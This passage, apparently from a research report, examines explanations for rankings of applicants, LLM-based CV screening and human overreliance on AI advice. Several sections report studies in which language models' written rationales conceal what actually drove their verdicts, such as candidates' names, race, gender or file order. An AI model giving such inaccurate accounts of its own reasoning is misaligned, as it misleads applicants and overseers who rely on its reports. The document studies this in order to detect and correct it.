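GPA has twice the weight of the essay but a much weaker correlation with applicants' final ranking. Publishing only the weights could mislead applicants about which mark separated people in this pool. The correlations alone could suggest that GPA hardly matters, although one more GPA point adds as much to the score as one more SAT point.

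The college could print the weights before anyone applies, but it can only calculate this year's correlations afterwards. Last year's correlations might be a poor guide if the applicants were different. Fay couldn't learn from either column why she lost to Eli, because both describe the whole ranking.

NYU's *Hiring and AI* describes a proposal by Julia Stoyanovich, one of the researchers behind ShaRP, to give job applicants two labels. The first would list the hiring criteria. Anyone rejected would then get a second, showing where they missed the criteria or compared unfavourably with others. She also wants managers to see which factors the software uses, so they can decide whether to change them.

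For Fay, the first label should include the tie-breaking rule along with the weights, so that she could object to alphabetical order before she lost an interview because of it. The second label could show that she had the same score as the last person selected. But if the college used a complicated learned ranker, a program would have to write the second label after the fact, and that label could mislead her in any of the ways described above.

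### Surprising results from a known formula

People may be unable to predict what a formula will do even when it is published. For example, the essay shaped the college's top four despite its low weight. Pliatsika and colleagues looked for other examples using artificial data with two or three features. When they kept the formula the same but changed how the marks were distributed, different features became important. The features that varied most tended to decide who came top, but in the middle of the list a feature that varied less could matter more.

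A feature with only two values, such as having a certificate or not, could split the ranking into blocks, with the other feature deciding the order within each block. A feature that varied little could still dominate if its weight was large enough. In some datasets, certain changes moved people from the top half of the list into the top tenth, so a small improvement can move an applicant up more than a few places.

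The same thing happens with real data. In the ranking of computer science departments, the relative importance of Systems and AI research shifted between the top and the rest of the list, even though the same formula scored every department. So a statement such as "Systems matters most" could be right for the top departments but poor guidance for one near the middle.

So a readable ranker still needs explanations for individual people, because someone has to apply the formula to the marks of everyone in the pool to work out what happened to Fay. But the college can calculate this from the rule it actually used, and an auditor with the same marks can repeat the calculation. With a formula this simple, the college could also have run the ranking on past applicants before adopting it, and would probably have noticed the problem with breaking ties alphabetically.

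## Can a language model that ranks people state its real reasons?

Even a readable formula needs marks, and someone has to read the essays to produce them. The college could have a language model mark the essays, or give it the complete files and ask it whom to interview. The model could then write Fay a plain-English paragraph about her application. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organisations already screen CVs with general-purpose language models they haven't adapted to the task.

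### Scores, pairs and lists

*BlitzRank* (2026) describes three ways to rank with a language model. The model can score each candidate separately, compare them two at a time, or put a whole list in order.

Scoring applicants one at a time takes the least computation, but the model can't compare them with each other. Comparing pairs takes far more as the pool grows, because eight applicants make 28 pairs and 200 make 19,900. The results can also be circular, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. A list too long for one request has to be split into overlapping batches of, for example, 20 applicants.

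The ranking method limits what the model's written rationale can explain. A rationale for Fay's score includes nothing about Eli. A rationale for a comparison between them would answer the question Fay is most likely to ask, but it would cover only that comparison.

A language model writes its text in order, so reasons it writes after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict. Reasons it writes first, called a chain of thought, can influence it, because the model uses its earlier text as it continues. Writing them first seems to help, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judging other models' answers became less consistent when told to give a verdict without explaining it first. But the model can still use the whole file, so something it never wrote down can also affect the verdict.

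A feature attribution, by contrast, comes from the model's behaviour, whatever the model writes.

### Two CVs that differ only in name

The standard way to test a rationale against the model's behaviour is to change one detail in the input, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the rationale mentions that detail.

In one example from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same CV twice for an IT job at Meta, once as Tamika Williams (she/her) and once as Todd Baker (he/him). The model recommended interviewing Williams and rejecting Baker.

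| In both CVs | Reasoning about Williams | Reasoning about Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Government and military experience | The core skills are transferable | Counts against him in a competitive field |
| Layout of the CV | Worth an interview despite some format issues | Outdated |
| No location given | Not raised | A possible problem |

Either rationale would look reasonable in a letter, and neither gives the candidate's name, race or gender as a reason. Only the comparison shows that something other than the stated reasons decided the outcome.

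One pair of CVs that differ only in the name can't prove much, since a model's decision may change after any small edit. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many CVs and count the changes in each direction. If 60 CVs out of 1,000 get an interview only under name A and 20 only under name B, the gap in interview rates is 4 percentage points. If 40 change in each direction, the model is unstable but favours neither name overall.

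This test finds rationales that leave out a real influence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls such rationales incomplete, and calls a rationale unsound if it cites something that had no influence. A letter that attributes Fay's rejection to her essay would be incomplete if her name also counted against her, and unsound if the essay made no difference.

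The test also misses cases where people receive the same verdict but unequal explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system rejects two equally qualified candidates but gives one detailed advice and the other a single curt sentence, so only the first learns anything useful.

### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks ran the name test on 111 real IT CVs, using names and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race and gender. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple requests, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates small. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. These gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

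When researchers used Meta's description and asked for only a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the measurable gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% should get an interview. That instruction makes the task more like ranking people for a limited number of places.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no rationale that mentioned race or gender, even where the gaps were clear. The researchers then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the name or pronoun had changed the verdict, and found no acknowledgment of the candidate's race or gender.

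Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While a model processed a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5.

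This is much better evidence of what influenced the verdicts than the rationales are. It also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, so deleting names would not have been enough.

However, the edit also seems to have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general. The model's average acceptance rate rose 13.5 points in the realistic setting, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks mainly attribute such changes to correcting the bias, but raising the less favoured group's rate to match the other's would increase the average by only half the gap, which is less than 8 points even for the largest gap they report. An employer also can't make such an edit to a commercial model that it can only query.

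### Later tests

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the name test and extended it to other features in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One language model suggests what might influence a decision, such as a formal writing style, and the program creates matching pairs of applications. The researchers call an influence unverbalised if it shifts decisions significantly but appears in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

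Seven models were tested on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black, usually without saying so. These effects were about 3 to 5 points. In admissions, four models accepted applicants with white-sounding names 3 to 6 points less often. Some models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and the program found this without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

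One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers' check counts a feature as mentioned even when the response dismisses it as irrelevant, as some of Grok's did with applicants' backgrounds in loan cases. A model could therefore pass the check by dismissing a feature that does affect its decisions.

Some of the program-made pairs may also be flawed, even though an automated quality check removed 42% of the suggested features, partly because the edits changed other things too. However, when the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected the bias in 85% of cases.

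*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant overall effect of names in four recent open models. The study used Indian surnames and did not try to repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment, so it doesn't overturn their earlier result. Individual scores still varied between names. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. With a cut-off of 73, the score that best matched the model's own shortlisting decisions, only Duraisamy would be shortlisted. Other differences went the opposite way, so they may have cancelled out in the average.

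### Do reasoning models mention hints?

In another version of the test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that written reasoning is not always faithful. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering.

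*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that, on exam-style questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still left out the hint's influence in about two cases out of five.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the college left a note in Kat's file saying that the dean liked her, a high score on one hint test would not show that the model would mention the note.

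Reasoning training may not reduce unstated biases either. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on loan decisions and found the same number of unstated biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without reasoning training.

### The order of the files

Something as irrelevant as the order of the CVs can affect the result, even when nobody has put a hint in the file. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of CVs in which one had clearly better qualifications. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it came first. The researchers conclude that the weaker CV won more often than the stronger one in that position, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the strongest CV was most likely to win if it came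 last.

If a college sent its files in alphabetical order, the model would get Eli's file before Fay's. Fay might win because her file came second, even though the college's own tie-break favours Eli. The model would write about her grades whether or not the order decided the result. If the college swapped the files, the model might write an equally convincing case for Eli.

Asking the same question twice would not reveal whether the order of the options affects the answer. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a commercial judging model compared pairs of political texts and picked the same winner in 98.6% of exact repeats, but swapping the order of the texts changed the winner in 8.5% to 8.8% of pairs. The title distinguishes this model from language models, so those rates may not apply to them, but repeating a question and reordering its options are still different tests for a language model.

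*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that inconsistent judgments by language models are concentrated in pairs of similar quality. A college comparing Eli with Fay should at least ask the model in both orders. If the answers disagree, the college should treat the two as tied, and it could truthfully tell Fay that the model did not reliably rank one above the other.

Scoring applicants separately avoids order effects, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out, but the result can still depend on how the question is asked. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV for a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions every time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found that the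 answer with the higher score often lost a direct comparison. An applicant could therefore get a good reason for winning or for losing, depending on the method.

### Scores for research proposals

Research funders face a similar problem, with many proposals and few grants. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six open models on 2,267 British applications. Scores from one of them, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. The reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.24 with one another. The model's scores therefore predicted a reviewer's score nearly as well as another reviewer's did, but both correlations are weak.

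*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that models predicted human scores almost as well from the title and abstract as from the full proposal. It calls the models' scores "pattern-based guesses". If they are, a model's comments on a proposal's detailed methods may have had little to do with the score it gave.

The same paper suggests using such scores to break ties and claims this would be at least as fair as a committee's decision. For Fay, this would replace alphabetical order, an arbitrary rule she can see, with a judgment that may be just as arbitrary but is much harder to object to because it comes with persuasive reasons.

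Newer models may be better at scoring. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 submissions to a machine learning conference were closer to the human average than an individual reviewer's were. It cautions that such agreement doesn't rule out bias towards certain writing styles.

### Does the stated reason make a difference?

A rationale can be accurate but incomplete. *TRIAGE* (2026) studies a system that uses a language model's reasoning to predict patients' risk. To test whether the measurements cited in its rationales affected its predictions, the researchers erased them for 1,000 patients and ran the system again. The more cited measurements they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the original ones, while erasing the same number at random had little effect. This is good evidence that the cited measurements influenced the predictions,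 but other information may have influenced them too.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested reasons for rejection by adding the information that was supposedly missing. The candidates were possible answers to questions about films and people, not job applicants. If the stated reason was that a profile gave no date of death, Rastogi added a sentence with a date and asked the model again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

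In the main test of about 380 questions, the model switched to the rejected candidate in 25 cases only when given the relevant sentence, and in 7 cases only when given the irrelevant one. The stated reason seemed to matter somewhat. But the result was not significant with three other models, and all six models were small. The relevant sentences also read more naturally, which may explain part of the difference.

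Rastogi found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. This simpler finding may be more useful to a rejected applicant like Fay, who could spot such a mistake by checking her own file.

Even a true reason that influenced the decision may not be enough to help a rejected applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that when several rules each justify a refusal, a language model may explain only one, so the applicant fixes that problem and is refused again.

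### Reasons that someone can check

Written reasoning may be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is true of hard problems that need step-by-step work, whereas a model can easily invent a plausible case for or against a CV. Marks works at Anthropic, which develops Claude, though this isn't a company statement. If the college asked a model to apply its formula, the written arithmetic might well be how the model reached the total, and anyone could check it. A model's written reasons for its judgment of an essay give much less assurance that it reached the judgment that way.

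The college can make those judgments easier to check with a rubric, a list of requirements that the model marks as present, absent or unclear. Roy and colleagues tested this by removing three required qualifications from each CV. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. A recruiter could find such errors by comparing the rubric with the CV, but could not check a general remark about "fit" this way.

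*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The model first collects quotations from each candidate's material for every criterion, and nobody can change these notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each candidate on every criterion, and the scores determine the ranking. The final explanation must refer to the same notes.

This doesn't record the model's computation, and the model could still choose unflattering quotations for one applicant and better ones for another. But Fay could check that the quotations are hers and, if the weights are fixed, recalculate the total. If the notes leave out her name, her name can affect her scores only through which quotations the model chose. The college could test for that by changing the name on her file and seeing whether the quotations change.

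## Do explanations change trust or reduce overreliance?

Quotations from an applicant's file only protect anyone if somebody checks them. Fay has good reason to check because she wants the interview. The admissions officer has less reason, since she has many other files to read and can already use the ranking to decide whom to invite. In theory, explanations should help her notice when the ranking is wrong, for example because a clerk mistyped Kat's essay mark. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly with members of the public and with tasks simpler than choosing people from a ranked list.

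### What the experiments measure

In the usual experiment, participants decide a case on their own, then see the AI's advice and decide again. Only some of them also see an explanation. The researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty used this two-step procedure, and four showed the advice with the case and had participants decide once (some studies did both).

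The two-step procedure shows what the advice changed. If an officer would have rejected Kat anyway, agreeing with the ranker doesn't show that she relied on it. But the procedure also makes participants think before they see the advice, which people at work often don't do. An officer who opens a ranked list sees the order before she has read any files, so she may rely on the ranking more than participants in these experiments rely on their advice.

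Suppose an officer at a large college receives a ranker's recommendations on 100 applicants, and 30 of the recommendations are wrong because of typing errors. She could find each error by comparing the typed marks with the marked papers. The table shows her decisions without an explanation and three effects that an explanation might have.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Times she agrees | Correct decisions |
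|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| She follows more right advice | 60 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| She follows more advice of both kinds | 57 | 18 | 75 | 69 |
| She follows more wrong advice | 50 | 25 | 75 | 55 |

Each explanation raises agreement from 65 to 75, but correct decisions range from 55 to 75. Agreement alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an explanation helped.

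Accuracy can also be misleading, because it can rise even when the officer is no better at finding typing errors. If she becomes ten percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong, she misses three more errors but makes four more correct decisions overall, because most of the advice is right. Researchers can see this only if they count her responses to right and wrong advice separately.

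A questionnaire couldn't replace those counts, because the officer might report the same confidence in the ranker in every row. She may also follow the ranker without trusting it, for instance to save time or reduce her workload, two of the motives mentioned in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*.

### Trust in explanations with nothing in them

"Placebic" explanations look like reasons but add no useful information, such as "The system placed Fay fifth after analysing her application." *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues as showing that such explanations can increase trust. It also cites 2021 research by Chromik and colleagues, in which explanations could lead people to overestimate how well they understood a model. If officers say they trust a ranker more since it began giving reasons,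 the college can't conclude that the reasons were informative.

Explanations can also persuade people of something false. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier fact-checking experiments in which fluent summaries led people to wrong conclusions. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people recruited online assessed a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. The model was right about four claims and wrong about four. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the screen, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

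All three groups saw the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, with references to the documents. Another also saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. The third saw no explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
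| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts or how much they said they trusted the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the same study, reports a separate test for wrong verdicts, which also found no significant difference. The experiment had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed smaller ones.

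Participants who had an explanation were much less likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough information to decide. Reading less saves time if the explanation describes the documents correctly, but if it omits a sentence that contradicts the verdict, people who stop early will miss that sentence.

People checked less in this experiment, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations pointed to particular passages, which may have made mistakes easier to notice. The researchers also edited the explanations for quality, and the documents were short. An explanation of a fifty-page file would be harder to compare with the original.

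Participants also looked for signs of quality when they had little information. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. An officer might react the same way to a chart of Shapley values, trusting it for its exact numbers even if it doesn't answer her question.

### Does stated trust predict what people do?

After judging the eight claims, participants in the fact-checking experiment answered ten questions about whether the system was competent and honest and whether they would act on its information. Warren and colleagues found that participants with higher total scores tended to use the AI's verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425), report more use of the explanations (0.26), and use the documents less (−0.29).

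A correlation of 0.425 would mean that trust scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the verdicts. That may overstate the link between trust and behaviour, because several of the questions are directly about willingness to rely on the system. The thesis calls the same scale "subjective reliance" instead of trust. Because people answered the questions at the end, using the verdicts may also have raised their trust scores, rather than trust leading them to use the verdicts.

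A more serious problem with the figure is that both the paper and the thesis report a negative correlation within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining groups can turn negative correlations into a positive one only if the groups' averages are far apart. Here the average trust scores ran from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and the groups used between 52% and 58% of the verdicts. Differences that small can't produce a correlation of 0.425, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

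The study can't show how closely trust and reliance are related until someone corrects its errors, but participants' comments support the link between distrust and checking. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This suggests that a college might not want to maximize its officers' trust in the ranker, since the officers who doubt it are probably the ones who open the files.

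### More correct decisions, but no better at finding errors

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly when they can see how it reached its advice. They showed 240 people used-car listings from a German website and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. GPT-5.1, a language model, advised participants on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

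Each of the four groups had 60 people, and each person judged 16 cars. The first group saw only the model's overall advice. The second also saw its advice based on the photographs alone and its advice based on the technical details alone. The third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and the fourth saw all three pieces of advice, each with its own explanation.

The paper reports each outcome as a share of all decisions. The table converts these into how often people followed right and wrong advice.

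| What people saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 |
| All three pieces of advice | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 |
| Overall advice, explained | 63.9% | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 |
| All three, each explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

The last column shows how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, on a scale from 0 (following both equally often) to 100 (following all the right advice and none of the wrong). With the fullest display, people made about five more correct decisions per hundred than with the overall advice alone, but their score in this column hardly rose. Their decisions improved mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right.

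Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the share of correct decisions, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Raees and Papangelis cite a stricter definition, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that definition, appropriate reliance barely improved in the same experiment.

How much people gain from agreeing with the AI more often depends on how often the AI is right. The group with the fullest display beat the group with overall advice by 5.1 points. If the AI had been right only half the time, and participants had still followed right and wrong advice at the rates seen in the study, that lead would have been 0.6 points. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the group with the fullest display would have done worse than the group with overall advice.

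Following every recommendation would have given the right answer 75% of the time, and all four groups did worse than that. Participants overrode about 30% of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They therefore relied too much on wrong advice and too little on right advice, sometimes in the same session. Making them more sceptical would have reduced the first kind of mistake but increased the second.

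The statistical evidence for the improvement is also fairly weak. The effect of written explanations only just passed the researchers' planned test, and the effect of showing the separate pieces of advice did not. The clearer, and worrying, result is that showing the separate pieces reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%.

### Agreement that proves nothing

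In the car experiment, showing people the model's separate advice from the photographs and from the technical details had almost no effect when the two conclusions differed. When they agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%).

People seem to have taken the agreement between the two conclusions as a sign that the advice was right, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions matched. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An officer could likewise mistake three favourable results for three separate opinions if one language model marked an essay, scored the complete file and then recommended an interview.

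Participants in the fact-checking experiment also responded to the model's stated certainty. They used 62.6% of its verdicts when the certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was below. Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the model was right equally often in both cases. Participants therefore couldn't use the stated certainty to tell whether a verdict was right, yet it changed their decisions far more than the explanations did.

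Confidence figures might still help if they were accurate. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research lab's summary of its own study, concludes that confidence figures can guide people's reliance but need careful calibration. When a system is well calibrated, the recommendations it reports with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A college can't assume that a ranker is well calibrated. It would have to compare past recommendations with the right answers, and there may be no right answer when applicants are as close as Eli and Fay.

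Disagreement between pieces of advice could be a useful warning for the same reason, provided the system is wrong more often when they disagree. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for reliability. In their experiment, nobody told participants whether a conflict should worry them, and participants never found out which of their decisions were right. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked at the separate conclusions, so some may have missed the conflict.

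### What happens across many experiments

The car experiment fits an older pattern. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a more favourable 2023 result by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people who saw which features mattered most followed right advice more often and rejected wrong advice as often as before.

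Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results in their review of 22 studies, which tested explanations and other measures meant to improve reliance. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. This count gives small and large experiments equal weight, so it can't show how large any benefit is.

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of multiple studies and gives some more weight than others. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison. In the car experiment, the AI alone scored 75%, so a group could gain several points from its advice and still score lower than the AI. The result also covers working with AI in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

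*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles about tasks where people choose among fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations performed better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (7,706 participants).

The second comparison matters most for a college that already has a ranker and is deciding whether to add explanations. The true gain may be even smaller than the average, because Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered nine articles and appeared in 2022, found a benefit from explained AI support but no added benefit from explanations over AI predictions alone.

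Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that give similar examples, and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance. The pooled evidence therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one type for improving officers' decisions, though the choice still matters for Fay's letter.

These averages measure performance, so they could hide changes in reliance. If an explanation leads people to follow more right advice and more wrong advice, the gains and losses partly cancel out. A small average gain could therefore come from explanations that barely affect anyone or from explanations that make people much more compliant. Performance would be similar in both cases until the ranker started making more mistakes.

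### Reasons that people can check

An explanation of the model may also fail to help when the mistake is somewhere else. If the clerk mistyped Kat's essay mark, a faithful explanation will make the rejection look sensible, and the officer will have no reason to check the essay itself.

Mishra and colleagues think this may explain their own results, since their explanations described how the model had judged a car but gave no new evidence about the car. They compare this with a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

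In a 2024 paper, Fok and Weld argued that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Mishra and colleagues take from their work the idea that an explanation is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. The officer could confirm "The essay's share was −2/3" only by rerunning the ranking, and doing so would not reveal the typing error. If she is told "The system has an essay mark of 2, and here is the marked essay," she can compare the two numbers in a few seconds, even if she knows nothing about Shapley values.

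People seem much more likely to check sources when checking takes little effort. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which the AI linked to outside pages and people followed only 10% to 28% of the links, or about 7% in one case involving health. The tasks differed in other ways, so ease of access may not explain the whole gap. The explanations in the fact-checking experiment also referred to the documents, which may have prompted people to look, although participants who saw no explanations opened even more.

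Participants may also have been careful because, when they doubted a verdict, they could choose "do more research" without having to do any. An officer who makes the same choice has to find the time. If one typed mark in 50 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, she will spend two and a half hours, on average, for every mistake she finds. Preventing one wrong rejection would take even longer, because most mistakes would not change who gets an interview.

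*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes models in which people decide whether to rely on a system by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. In these models, an officer who skips a check may be making a reasonable decision about her time, but she is still overrelying whenever the advice is wrong. An explanation can change her decision if it makes checking quicker, but a longer explanation may make checking slower because she has to read it as well.

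Checking was probably less worthwhile in the experiments than it is at work. Both the fact-checkers and the people judging cars received a fixed payment, so careful participants earned no more than careless ones. An officer may have a stronger reason to avoid mistakes or to finish quickly.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing requires people to do some work before a system gives its answer, rather than relying on them to check it. In the version Buçinca and colleagues studied in 2021, people had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's. According to Mishra and colleagues, this reduced overreliance but took more effort.

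For the college, it would mean hiding the ranking until the officer had made her own choice. If she had to do this for every applicant, the ranker would save her little time. Hiding the ranks only near the cut-off would take less time. She might read the files of Eli, Fay and Kat without seeing their ranks, choose one for the last interview and then check which one the formula had ranked highest. This would expose the tie between Eli and Fay, because she would have to decide between them herself. It would not protect an applicant like Osi if a serious typing error had put him at the bottom, so someone would also have to check a few files from further down.

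Partial explanations are a milder way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, with 474 participants in total, in which people either looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. The paper concludes that partial explanations can be valuable where reducing overreliance is critical, as in medical diagnosis.

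Both tasks have answers that a person can verify. Anyone can add up the lengths along two routes and see which is shorter, so they can finish a calculation that the explanation starts. An officer reading "strong leadership potential" has no calculation to finish. Partial explanations might work for Kat's marks and the formula's weights, but it is much less clear that they would work for a language model's opinion of her essay.

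These methods may also help some people more than others. Psychologists call how much a person enjoys thinking hard their "need for cognition". The 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues found that people with less of it were more likely to overrely, and the 2025 experiments found that people with more of it benefited more from AI explanations. If both results hold generally, explanations give the least help to the people most likely to overrely. However, CG3HCI's study suggests that personality plays a smaller role than expected in complex decisions, so a college shouldn't try to solve the problem by selecting officers who enjoy thinking hard.

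### Why the results differ so much

Task difficulty is one likely reason. People find obvious mistakes without an explanation, and if the task is far beyond them, they can't judge the explanation either. Explanations are most likely to help when people could find the mistake but might overlook it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* points out that studies often ignore differences in difficulty.

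The car experiment provides a hint of this. Some participants saw only the overall advice, so they couldn't know whether the photographs and the technical details had led the model to different conclusions. They still rejected wrong advice more often when the conclusions differed (46.2%) than when they matched (37.5%), perhaps because the prices in those cases looked suspicious to anyone. The evidence is thin, since only eight cars had wrong advice of each kind, but it suggests that which mistakes the researchers include could affect the result as much as the explanation does.

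What people already know also matters in some cases. Participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice, but in the fact-checking experiment, having heard of a claim before made no difference, perhaps because everyone could read the documents.

Explanations can also interfere with how people use what they already know. Haag cites a 2023 finding by Bauer and colleagues that explanations changed how people weighed information and made their decisions worse, and contrasts it with the hope that explanations will encourage people to reconsider a first impression. For example, an officer may know that a particular school gives unusually low grades, but an explanation that keeps drawing her attention to GPA could lead her to give that knowledge too little weight.

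Studies that claim to measure the same thing often measure different things. The two definitions of appropriate reliance lead to different conclusions about the car experiment, and the fact-checking study and the thesis that reprints it use different names for the same questionnaire. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies with human participants, introduces a separate tool for judging how precisely researchers define and measure psychological concepts. Its results are still preliminary.

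An experiment on rankings would also need to measure how a mistake about one applicant affects others. In the car experiment, a mistake about one car had no effect on the next. At the college, the officer can only move someone into the top four by moving someone else out. If she wrongly overrides the ranking to interview Kat, Eli loses his place, and both applicants get the wrong result.

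## Do these findings hold for professionals who work through ranked lists?

Most people in those experiments had no experience of the task, and they looked at every case. An admissions officer works down a list, so the ranking also decides which files she opens. She may realise during an interview that she chose the wrong person, but if the ranking wrongly puts Kat sixth, the mistake may never come to light. The officer also has deadlines, years of practice and knowledge that the ranker lacks, such as which schools grade harshly.

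*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that most research on people working with AI is done in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, without the time limits, organisational pressure and scarce resources of real agencies. A few researchers have studied professionals doing tasks close to their own jobs.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

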